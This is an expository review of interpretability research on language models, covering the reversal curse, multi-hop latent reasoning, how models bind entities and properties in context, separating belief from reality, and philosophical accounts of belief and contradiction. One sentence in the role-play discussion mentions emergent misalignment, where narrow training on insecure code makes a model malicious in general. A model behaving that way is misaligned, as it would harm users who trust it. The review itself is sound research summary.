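In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute much of the problem to the training objective. If Tom Smith always comes before Mary Stone in the text, next-token prediction raises the probability of "Mary Stone" given "Tom Smith", but it never trains the model to predict "Tom Smith" from "Mary Stone". They tested this with GLM, a model that can also learn by filling in blanks using the text on both sides. After training on Berglund and colleagues' invented facts, the 2-billion-weight version answered 88% of reverse questions correctly if it had learned by filling in blanks, and 0% if it had learned by predicting the next token. For the 10-billion-weight version, the figures were 74% and 0%.

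However, filling in blanks gives the model practice at nearly the reverse question. If the blank covers "Tom Smith", the model must predict the name from "'s wife is Mary Stone". Coda-Forno and colleagues showed that success depends on this practice. They used similar training methods on three sets of invented facts, but never covered the entity that came first. Accuracy on reverse questions fell to 0% on all three sets, from as high as 100%.

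They also found little sign that the successful models had a single representation of each fact. The activations just before the answer differed greatly between the two directions, and a linear probe could not reliably find anything distinctive about the difference. Coda-Forno and colleagues interpret this as the models storing each fact as two separate entries, one for each direction. Some difference is expected, though, because the model is about to write "Mary Stone" in one case and "Tom Smith" in the other.

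Wang and Sun's JEPA experiment changes both the training objective and the connection between an entity's two roles, so it doesn't separate the two explanations. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They kept next-token prediction and added training examples that link each entity to itself. A model with 1 billion weights then answered about 50% of reverse questions correctly, compared with almost none when it had learned only the forward facts. Reversal is therefore possible with next-token prediction, though the remaining failures may have other causes.

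Controlled experiments in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) indicate that models can learn what an inverse relation means and still fail because of word order. Training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions, but this could happen with either one shared representation or two separate entries.

Another test would take a model that can answer in both directions and teach it, only in the forward direction, that Tom Smith's wife is someone else. If the model has one entry for the marriage, it should also stop naming him as Mary Stone's husband. In ordinary models, edits to a fact tend not to carry over to its reverse.

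### Texas between Dallas and Austin

In a two-step question, the same entity is the answer to the first step and the subject of the second. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can first work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital, although the prompt never names the state. It might also have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

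In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes this sentence. They trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks using 30 million features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, and traced how the features affected one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

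Because the auxiliary network only approximates the model, the researchers tested this path by changing activations in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. In the most informative test, they recorded the California features from the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they then suppressed the Texas features in the original sentence and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

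The swap is strong evidence that the answer depends on a representation of the state. But Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut alongside the two-step path, so the representation of Texas explains only part of the answer. They selected examples that their method could explain well, which were about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model had also inferred California from "Oakland", so the swap doesn't test whether reading the word "California" would have produced an interchangeable representation.

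Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested how interchangeable such representations are in a small model trained from scratch on invented facts. The equivalent in the Dallas example would be to take the representation of Texas formed in answer to "the state containing Houston" and insert it into the question about Dallas. Early in training, the model usually failed after the swap, so its representation of an entity depended on which fact had led to it. Later, swaps succeeded more often, and accuracy on new two-step questions rose at about the same time. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that the model needed a consistent representation to combine facts it had not seen together.

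Even with a consistent representation, the model never learned to answer two-step questions whose second fact had appeared in training only on its own. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what the upper layers learn from single facts. When the model processes "the capital of Texas", its lower layers produce a representation of Austin, and the upper layers only have to turn it into a word. In a two-step question, the representation of Texas forms only in the middle layers. The upper layers then have to look up its capital, which they never learned to do from the single fact.

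Wang and Sun's idea of inconsistency between roles also applies here. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) points out that a simple two-step task doesn't require a model to treat an entity in its output as the same entity in its input. Adding examples that map each linking entity to itself largely solved the problem in small models, much as it helped Ma and colleagues with reversal.

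### When the linking entity appears too late

Large pretrained models show signs of the same difficulty. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" in six models from the Llama and Pythia families. They excluded prompts that a model could answer without the song or without the word "performer". They then used Patchscopes, which uses a separate prompt to identify the entity encoded in a model's activations, to find the first layer that yielded the right name.

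In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, John Lennon became readable at the end of the song title around layer 8, and Yoko Ono at the end of the prompt around layer 17. These averages come from questions the model answered correctly. Across the models, the linking entity was readable in only 41% to 78% of cases, so the models may sometimes use another route or represent the entity in a form the test misses.

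Biran and colleagues suspected that some questions fail because the model identifies the linking entity only after the layers that could supply the second fact. The LLaVA models had a similar problem with photographs, often identifying a person too late to retrieve facts about them. To test this, the researchers selected questions that a model answered wrongly although it could give each fact separately. They took activations from a later layer and inserted them at an earlier layer in a second run, so that they passed through the layers in between again. This back-patching produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position in the prompt.

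These percentages are upper estimates of what back-patching could achieve, because a question counted as a success if any pair of layers worked. With many pairs tested, some may also have worked by chance. The timing evidence is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the linking entity became readable at layer 11.9 on average when the model failed, compared with 8.9 when it succeeded. But in two of the six models, it became readable slightly earlier when the model failed.

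If the problem is that the result comes too late, sending it through the same layers again should help. Zhang and colleagues built a looped version of their small model, which runs the same layers twice and uses the output of the first pass as the input to the second. The looped model could combine facts that the ordinary model had learned only separately. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) reports that in Ouro, a family of pretrained looped models, later passes also redirect the search for the second fact.

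Longer questions fit this sequence less well. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found that on four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer was readable at the end of the prompt by layer 4.2 on average, while the first linking entity became readable at the subject only at layer 5.6. They suggest that models recall many related facts at once in early layers and select among them later, so a failure may mean that the right fact was recalled too weakly. They did not find this reversed order on two-step questions. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that models trained specifically on multi-step questions look up facts one layer after another, and argues that such models need more layers as the number of steps grows. Models may therefore use different methods depending on their training and the question.

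### How well recent models combine facts

A model can also answer a two-step question correctly without taking two steps. Yang, Kassner and colleagues give an example in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, which asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Texts about Johansson often mention the United States, so a model could give the right country without knowing anything about the Olympics. They therefore excluded questions whose first entity and answer may have occurred together in the training data.

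Invented facts avoid this problem. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two newly learned facts without writing out the intermediate step. They could sometimes combine a new fact with one from their original training. This may be because a familiar linking entity, unlike an invented one, has already appeared in many texts as both a subject and an answer.

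Models have improved on real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, from January 2026, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Without any written reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones. The older Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%.

*ImplicitHop* (October 2026) compares how well models combine facts from memory and facts from the prompt. It tested one model each from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with reasoning switched off. When the models had to combine facts from memory, they correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-step questions, although they knew every fact involved. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 irrelevant chains of facts, all three correctly answered at least 94% of questions with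 up to three steps. That prompt contains the linking entity's name, so the model can read it instead of inferring it partway through the network.

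## A flower red in reality and purple in a painting

When a prompt supplies facts about invented people, a model can't rely on its weights and has to work out from the text which property belongs to whom. To answer "Who loves pie?" after reading "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie", a model has to link each food to the right person. Representing each person and each food isn't enough, because "Pete loves pie and Ann loves jam" mentions the same four. Researchers call this linking "binding", and it has to happen in the activations for that particular text.

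### Reading an entity's state from its mentions

Early evidence came from *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021). The paper studied two models, BART and T5, on texts that first describe the contents of several beakers and then give instructions for pouring and draining them. In both models' encoders, attention also covers later words, so the activations at a beaker's description can reflect what happens to it afterwards. From these activations, a linear probe recovered the final contents of about 75% of beakers, only modestly better than the 63% achieved by assuming that nothing had changed. When the probe used activations from a different beaker's description, it did barely better than always guessing the most common contents. But in a second dataset, based on text adventure games, the tokens of a different object worked almost as well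 as the right ones.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information. They took one text in which the first beaker is drained and another in which the second is drained, then copied the second beaker's activations from the second text into the first text. T5's next instruction was then consistent with both beakers being empty in 75% of cases, compared with 38% or less without the copying. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, traced the updating of an entity's state in Gemma and Llama models to a small group of attention heads.

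### Labels for pairs

The beaker experiments show where a model keeps an entity's properties, but not how it matches them to the entity. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models add a shared label to both members of a pair. Their texts placed each of two people in the capital of a country, for example Alice in the capital of France and Bob in that of Thailand. For pair number *k*:

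activation at the person = f(person) + b(k)

activation at the country = g(country) + c(k)

The labels b(k) and c(k) depend on the pair's number, not on who or what is in it. The model finds where Alice lives by matching her label to a country's. Adding c(2) − c(1) to the activations at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should therefore move Alice to Bangkok and Bob to Paris. In a LLaMA model with 30 billion weights, this lowered accuracy from 99% to 0% for the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second. Swapping the people's labels as well brought it back to 97% and 99%, and random vectors had almost no effect.

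Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, showed how Llama 3 70B uses such labels to answer a question. The model keeps one copy of the label next to the property and brings another to the end of the question. Attention then matches the two copies and retrieves the property. In one of their stories, the first drink is beer, the second is coffee, and the correct answer is "coffee". In another, the first drink is tea, and the correct answer is "tea". When they copied the activations at the end of the prompt from the tea story into the coffee story at layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", so the copied activations evidently encoded "the first drink". After layer 56, the same copying produced "tea", because by then the model had retrieved the word itself.

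### Three ways to retrieve a property

Retrieval by order works well for two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that it becomes unreliable in longer lists, where models combine it with two other mechanisms. They tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights on two tasks, and two of these models on all ten of their tasks. Suppose that the question is "What does Ann love?" and the answer is "pie":

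- The **positional mechanism** works out that Ann is in the second pair and retrieves the food from the second pair.
- The **lexical mechanism** looks for the pair that contains "Ann" and retrieves its food.
- The **reflexive mechanism** uses a pointer to the word "pie" itself, which the model has obtained in an earlier step, and finds that word in the text.

Some questions require the reflexive mechanism, even though it seems roundabout. In "Tim loves tea", attention at "Tim" can't reach "tea", which comes later, so the activations at "Tim" can't record what he loves. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model first has to get a pointer to Tim from somewhere else.

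To separate the three, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used pairs of texts like these:

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second pair | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third pair | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They copied the activations at the end of the question from text B into text A. If these activations carry a position, the model should answer "jam", the food in text A's second pair. If they carry the name "Ann", it should answer "ale", and if they carry a pointer to "pie", it should answer "pie". If the copying had no effect, the answer would still be "tea".

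When the text contained 20 groups of entities, position determined nearly all of the model's answers if it pointed to the start or end of the list. In the middle, position determined only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. For these middle positions, the model relied more on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last in its group, and more on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first.

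Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three in a formula that gives each group *i* a score:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. *N* is a bell curve that is wider in the middle of the list, and each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside is true and 0 otherwise. They fitted the weights *w* to Gemma-2-2B's answers, and the formula then predicted the model's probabilities on new combinations with 95% agreement. This figure measures how similar the predicted distribution is to the model's, not how often the model is right. Position alone scored 0.44, which is worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50).

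In long texts, models can have trouble retrieving even a clearly stated property. After Gur-Arieh and colleagues added 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical mechanism also weakened. Increasing model size alone doesn't solve the problem. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measures how many pairs a model can hold before recall falls halfway to chance. In the older Pythia family, the limit stayed between 3 and 6 pairs for models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, whereas Qwen2.5-3B reached the test's maximum of 24.

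### Two characters at one token

In these accounts, the activations at a token mostly describe the entity mentioned there. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, asked whether they can also describe another one. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each of which implied one of 15 traits, and recorded the activations at the end of every sentence. Their probe consisted of four classifiers, or slots, and a router for each character that learned which slots to use at each position:

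p = softmax(Σₖ αₖ Wₖᵀh)

Here *h* is the activation vector, *Wₖ* is the weights of slot *k*, αₖ is the share the router assigns to that slot, and *p* is the resulting probabilities of the 15 traits. If the model represented "Alice is tall" the same way everywhere, one slot would be enough. Across all characters and positions, the probe identified 30% of traits with one slot, 47% with two, and 56% with four.

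One slot specialised in the character described at the current position and another in the previous character. At the end of "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the activations contain Bob's trait in the current-entity slot and Alice's in the prior-entity slot. The two slots read from largely unrelated directions, which keeps "tall" from being attributed to Bob.

The model uses the prior-entity slot, the information about the previous character held at the current character's tokens, only for some purposes. Patching Bob's tokens changed the answer to "Who came after Alice?", and altering the previous character's trait in this slot could make the model report that two neighbouring characters had opposite traits. But when the model was asked whether anyone in the list was tall, patching the information about Alice at Bob's tokens had almost no effect. The model used Alice's own tokens to answer,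 although a probe could read her trait from either place.

This limit matters when a sentence requires two bindings for one word. Bogdan and Lindsey tested models on "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance on who prepares or consumes what, and several much larger models also made many errors. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. The newest models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, usually got the combined version right too, but the experiment doesn't show how they did so.

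### One mechanism for several kinds of context

One person can also have several properties of a similar kind, such as a birthplace and a home. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that models handle this with a grid in activation space. The position of "Berlin" in the grid depends on whose city it is and on whether that person was born there or lives there. For a flower that is red in reality and purple in a painting, the model also has to keep track of the context in which each colour applies, because the flower and the property are the same in both cases.

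Formal theories of meaning treat beliefs, hypothetical situations and the past separately, because they follow different logical rules. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier instead proposed that people use the same basic operation to open a "mental space" for each. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested which account fits language models. A typical text described a cup as blue in reality and green in a painting, then mentioned the cup again. Other texts replaced the painting with a belief, a dream, a film, the past, yesterday, a hypothetical situation, a possibility or something a person had said.

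The main models were Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B. In Qwen, probes at the last mention of the cup recovered the real colour in 96% of cases and the painted one in 94%, compared with 25% by chance. To find out what selects between the colours, the researchers searched for a subspace, a small set of directions, that controls the choice:

1. Record the activations at the cup in a donor text about one kind of context, such as a hypothetical situation.
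2. Copy only the part that lies in the subspace into another text, h′ = h + RRᵀ(h_donor − h), where the columns of *R* are the directions.
3. Adjust *R*, but not the model, until this makes the model answer with the colour from the non-actual context.
4. Apply the same subspace, without further training, to a different kind of context, such as a belief.

In Qwen, copying along a single random direction changed 58% of the answers, and a direction the researchers built by hand changed no more. A learned subspace with four directions changed all of them. To test transfer between contexts, the researchers used eight directions and compared the results with those of random subspaces of the same size, which changed 28% to 38% of answers. The transfer index is 0 for the random result and 1 for the result on the original kind of context. If a random subspace changes 30% of answers, the transferred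 one changes 80%, and the result on the original kind of context is 100%, the index is (0.8 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3) = 0.71.

| Model | Answers changed, same kind of context | Answers changed, other kinds | Transfer index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81–85% | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 100% | 92% | 0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79–84% | 0.71 |

Steele and colleagues decided in advance to count an index of at least 0.7 as evidence of a shared mechanism. All three averages meet this threshold, but individual runs went as low as 0.67 in Qwen and 0.66 in Falcon3. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well than the others.

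The subspace might carry the colour itself, which would also let the intervention work across contexts. This is a particular concern in Qwen, where the researchers intervened at layer 34 of 36, after the attention heads that write the colours to the output. They repeated the test with a donor painting in a different colour. The model mostly switched to the painted colour in its own text, and gave the donor's colour in at most 13% of cases. They report this check only for paintings and only in Qwen models, so copied colours might still contribute to the transfer between contexts. In Falcon3, however, they intervened well before the layers that write the colours, and most of the control still transferred.

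Other results complicate the idea of a single mechanism. In larger models, the subspace that selects what Alice "used to believe" had no effect on selecting what she believes now, and vice versa. Steele and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model creates a new selector when one context is nested in another.

The experiments also don't test how belief depends on names. Someone can believe that Ilse Varga was born in Graz without believing that Ilse Brandt was, if they don't know that the two are the same woman. Statements about the past don't depend on names in this way. If Ilse Varga once lived in Graz, so did Ilse Brandt. The models treated belief much like the other contexts, but none of the texts gave an entity two names. The texts were also short and artificial, and the models' weights held no facts about the cups that could compete with the text.

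### When the contexts run together

A model can represent a flower as both red and purple without contradicting itself if the flower is red in reality and purple in a painting. A probe that looks only for colours would find both and might wrongly suggest a contradiction. A database could store the context as a further field, as in (flower, colour, reality, red) and (flower, colour, painting, purple). These two records would conflict only if they had the same context. Finding that a model has stored two values for one entity therefore isn't enough to show that it has a contradictory belief.

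If the separation fails, the model gives a value from the wrong context. Steele and colleagues deliberately caused this failure in a companion paper, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), using texts of the form "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." When they removed the directions in OLMo-2-7B's activations that select Anna's belief, the model's accuracy about her belief fell from 96% to 0%, and its answers shifted towards the real colour. Removing the directions that select reality had the opposite effect, and removing random directions changed almost nothing. A model that answers "red" to both questions is wrong about Anna's belief, but its answers don't contradict each other.

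The same failure occurs without intervention. Models that could distinguish what someone believes from what they used to believe had trouble with what someone "might believe", and put 40% to 96% of the probability on the actual colour. Small models sometimes just favour the colour mentioned last. In a story where two people paint a cup and a third sees only one of them do it, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy about the third person's belief differed by 28 points depending on who painted last. Larger models, including GPT-4.1, did not mix up the real and painted colours of eight objects, as long as the text stated the colours directly.

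Another intervention by Steele and colleagues comes closer to a contradiction, because it involves only one context. The model had to report an object's colour and also apply a rule that blue and green things go to Anna, and red and brown things to Ben. By swapping one subspace, the researchers could make Qwen2.5-3B report a blue cup as red while still giving it to Anna. In Falcon3, the same kind of swap also changed who got the cup in 49% of cases, so the two uses of the colour were less separate.

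## What counts as a contradictory belief in a model

When Steele and colleagues made a model report a blue cup as red but still give it to Anna, one internal state carried "red" and another carried "blue", and both concerned the same cup in the same context. But a car with two fuel gauges that disagree also has conflicting states about one tank, and few people would say the car has beliefs that contradict each other. Whether the model has contradictory beliefs depends on what makes an internal state a belief and what else has to match before two beliefs contradict each other.

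### Four conditions for a belief-like state

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for treating an internal state as a belief. A state can meet each condition more or less fully, and the paper leaves open whether any model has states that meet all four.

- **Accuracy**: what researchers decode from the state is mostly true, on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
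- **Coherence**: the decoded beliefs roughly obey logic and probability theory, survive rewording, and extend to combinations such as "A and B".
- **Uniformity**: the same way of decoding works across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- **Use**: the model relies on the state to work out its output, in the way that a believer relies on a belief.

High accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects truth, because other properties coincide with truth in most test data. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes that did very well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but their data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added some, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences. A probe that detects whether words usually occur together would succeed on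 the original sentences but would label "Paris is not the capital of France" as true.

Coherence doesn't require anyone to know the right answers, which makes it attractive for questions that nobody has settled. But it is a weak test. If *p* is the probability that a probe assigns to a sentence, coherence requires p(not A) = 1 − p(A). A probe that gets everything backwards, with q = 1 − p, passes too:

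q(not A) = 1 − p(not A) = p(A) = 1 − q(A)

Conjunctions reveal the error in a probe that labels true statements false and false statements true. When A is true and B is false, it labels A as false but "A and B" as true, which is a contradiction. However, no logical test can detect a probe that tracks what is true in some other possible world, because that world is also consistent. Herrmann and Levinstein add that a probe for what most Westerners believe would also be roughly coherent.

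A state can be uniform without tracking truth. For example, Gemma 2's feature for known entities works across subjects, but it doesn't represent any claim about them that could be true or false. A model might also track truth using different representations for different kinds of sentences. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the truth direction can differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but not a single belief-like representation. A probe that reads only one of these representations could therefore find one of two conflicting beliefs and miss the other.

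Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use by imagining a model that is asked what to take out in the rain: an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it should recommend the newspaper. But pushing them along a direction for disliking umbrellas would have the same effect, so a changed choice alone doesn't identify a belief. In another example, a shopper who wants to save money chooses between record players at $50 and $75. After an intervention on "75 is bigger than 50", the model recommends the $75 one "because it is cheaper", so the goal is still to save money and only the belief has changed.

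By this standard, the two colours in the cup experiment are weak candidates for beliefs, because each guided only one of two tasks that depend on the colour.

### Beliefs that predict behaviour

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because they doubt that its behaviour alone reveals stable beliefs. Interpretationists start from behaviour. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. On this view, no particular neuron or direction has to correspond to a belief. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider evidence from both internal representations and dispositions to act.

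Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the interpretationist idea into a test. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the hidden-role game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For every case they asked 16 questions, including requests for a probability, plain decisions and bets. They then assumed that a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. The probability of a "yes" to question *j* is

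logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z)

where logit(z) = log(z / (1 − z)), and βⱼ is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. If the answers had no common basis, a value of *z* inferred from some of them would not predict the others. For the most capable models it predicted them well, ranking 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order. Weaker models did much worse.

The formula also explains how answers can look contradictory when the belief behind them is the same. Suppose that a model puts an event at 60% but refuses a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. Accepting maximizes expected points at any probability above 1/3. But if α = −2 and β = 2 for this bet, the model becomes more likely than not to accept only when *z* exceeds 0.73, and at 0.6 it accepts about 23% of the time. It can therefore refuse the bet because its betting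 rule is cautious, while still believing the event is 60% likely. Smolin and Wilder found that models often set a higher threshold for bets than for other decisions, though this effect had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

Contradictions are harder to establish under interpretationism, because an interpreter attributes the beliefs that make a model's behaviour most rational. Suppose Ilse Varga and Ilse Brandt are the same woman, and a model gives Graz as Varga's birthplace and Linz as Brandt's. An interpreter could attribute to the model two contradictory beliefs, uncertainty, or ignorance that the names belong to one woman, depending on which best predicts its other answers. If a model's answers agree because two separate neurons both add "Graz", an interpretationist would say it has a belief, although someone looking for a single internal state would not find one.

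### Defining a contradiction

A model has a contradictory belief if it has two belief-like states about the same entity, in the same context of evaluation and held by the same believer, that cannot both be true. The context of evaluation is the situation and time that the claim is about, such as reality today, reality in 1990 or the world of a painting. Written as a database record, a belief has five fields:

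(believer, entity, relation, context, value)

Two beliefs contradict each other when their first four fields match and their values exclude each other. Whether two values exclude each other depends on the relation. Nobody can be born in both Graz and Linz, but someone born in Graz was also born in Austria, and a person can speak both French and German.

Beliefs also come in degrees. Since Ilse can't have been born in both cities, a coherent believer's probabilities for the two can't add up to more than 100%. A model that gives Graz 60% and Linz 40% is just unsure, but one that gives Graz 90% under the name "Varga" and Linz 80% under the name "Brandt" totals 170%, and at least one of its two confident beliefs must be false.

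Many apparent contradictions don't meet some part of this definition. For example, an outdated fact and a current one belong to different contexts. A model trained on news from many years may name two different people as the head of a company. If it names the right person for each year when the question includes a date, it has two beliefs about two times, much as it can represent a flower as red in reality and purple in a painting. If it names both people as the current head, the dates can't explain the conflict.

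Role play may not involve a second belief. A model can write as Charles Darwin that nobody understands heredity, then explain how DNA works in another conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) cites a study by Sturgeon, Africa and Black in which convincing historical roles left a model's representations of truth largely intact. The same study found broader changes after emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious in general. A truth probe is the natural way to tell a performance from a belief. However, Beckmann and Butlin also report a finding by Lampinen and colleagues that the direction separating true from false claims depends on the persona, so a probe trained on the ordinary assistant may misread a model in another role.

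Models usually choose their words at random from a probability distribution, so a guess can vary between samples and look like a contradiction. In the next table, one model is unsure about Ilse's birthplace however the question is worded. The other is confident each time, but its answer depends on whether the question uses "born" or "birthplace".

| | Unsure model | Model that depends on the wording |
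|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Graz" with "born" | 55% | 95% |
| Probability of "Graz" with "birthplace" | 55% | 5% |
| Two answers to the same wording disagree | 49.5% | 9.5% |
| Answers to the two wordings disagree | 49.5% | 90.5% |

Pooling all the answers would give close to an even split for both models. Only the second model is a candidate for a contradictory belief, and researchers can distinguish it from the first only by sampling each wording several times.

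When a model fails to retrieve knowledge it has stored, it has a gap in recall rather than a conflict between beliefs. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, couldn't name her son, and it had no rival belief about who he was. A guess that fills the gap can look like a conflicting belief, but it tends to change from sample to sample, and the model's answers to related questions don't follow from it.

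A model that answers "Graz" and then, after an objection, answers "Linz" has contradicted its earlier answer, but it may not have held both beliefs at once. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must be stable over time. They point out that stability requirements are much less widely accepted than requirements on beliefs held at one moment, and that methods for comparing a model's beliefs at different times are still immature. Confidence alone doesn't show how easily a belief will change. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compared beliefs to which a model gave similar probabilities, and found that those with lower stability scores moved further under repeated challenge in 83.3% of combinations of model and subject. Beliefs about where cities are were the most stable, with a typical score of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for beliefs about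 what medicines treat.

### Hesperus and Londres

People can have beliefs that conflict in this sense without any failure of reasoning. In 1892, the logician Gottlob Frege pointed out that it can be news to someone that the morning star is the evening star, although both are the planet Venus and nobody needs to be told that Venus is Venus. Goodsell (2013), in *Mental Files*, uses the ancient names, Hesperus for the evening star and Phosphorus for the morning star, to derive a puzzle:

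1. If a normal speaker sincerely agrees to a sentence after reflection, she believes what it states. Kripke called this the disquotational principle.
2. Thales sincerely agrees that Hesperus is bright, and also that Phosphorus is not bright.
3. A belief consists of a thing and a property attributed to it, however the believer thinks of the thing.
4. Thales therefore believes both that Venus is bright and that it is not.

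Yet Thales may be rational, since he couldn't discover his mistake by reflection alone. The usual response is to reject the third premise and say that beliefs also involve a mode of presentation, the way someone thinks of a thing. On this view, Thales has one belief about Venus as the evening star and another about Venus as the morning star. The two beliefs are logically consistent, even though they can't both be true.

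Kripke's *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979) made the problem harder to avoid. Pierre grows up in France, where he hears about London and comes to agree that "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an unattractive part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without translating it. He now agrees that "London is not pretty", but he doesn't realise that London is Londres, and he hasn't changed his mind about Londres. If the French sentence and its English translation express the same belief, Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it is not. Kripke also described Peter, who hears of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician and takes them for two men with the same name. Peter believes both that Paderewski had musical talent and that Paderewski had none, so the problem can arise even when both beliefs use the same name.

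The definition above counts Thales, Pierre and Peter as having contradictory beliefs because each has incompatible beliefs about the same real thing, but it doesn't make them irrational. This distinction affects how the contradiction can be fixed. Careful reasoning won't help Pierre until he learns that London is Londres. Similarly, a model that gives incompatible answers about "Obama" and "奥巴马" might have failed to connect the names, or it might have connected them and still have inconsistent facts.

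Researchers could tell these apart using a consequence that Goodsell describes. If Thales believes that Hesperus is bright and Phosphorus is large, he can't immediately conclude that something is both bright and large. Researchers could train a model on one set of facts about Ilse Varga and another about Ilse Brandt, then ask it which chemist has both a property from the first set and a property from the second. A model that treats them as two women should fail, even if it knows all the facts.

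### Mental files

Many philosophers describe such cases in terms of mental files. Someone who learns of a new person or place opens a file on it and adds information over time. Goodman's survey *Mental Files* (2024) traces the idea partly to Peter Strawson, who in 1974 imagined the mind as a machine with one card for each thing it knows about. When the machine learns that Ilse Varga is tall, it writes this on her card. When it learns that Ilse Varga and Ilse Brandt are the same person, it replaces their two cards with one that has both names and all the information from the old cards, without duplicates.

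Goodman explains why many philosophers think it isn't enough for the machine to keep both cards and note on each that the two women are the same person. Suppose a thinker believes "*a* was in my class" and "*b* lived three doors down", and wants to conclude that someone in the class lived three doors down. Adding the belief "*a* is *b*" helps only if the thinker already takes the *a* in this new belief to be the same as the *a* in the old one. Adding another belief to say so would raise the same question again. At some point, the mind has to treat two beliefs as being about one thing without a separate belief that they are. Keeping them in one file is meant to do this.

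A network could learn that two names refer to the same person by storing the identity as one more fact or by merging its representations of the two names. In the first case, after training on "Ilse Varga is Ilse Brandt", it might learn only to answer "Ilse Varga" when asked who Ilse Brandt is. In a merger, both names would lead to the same state or component, so that later layers extract the same facts from it. Even then, the earlier associations may remain in the weights, because training has no separate step that deletes them. To test for a merger, researchers could teach the model a new fact under one name only, then check whether it can answer under the other name and use the fact in further inferences. Giving the identity in the prompt tests something weaker, because attention can then connect the names for that one text without changing the weights.

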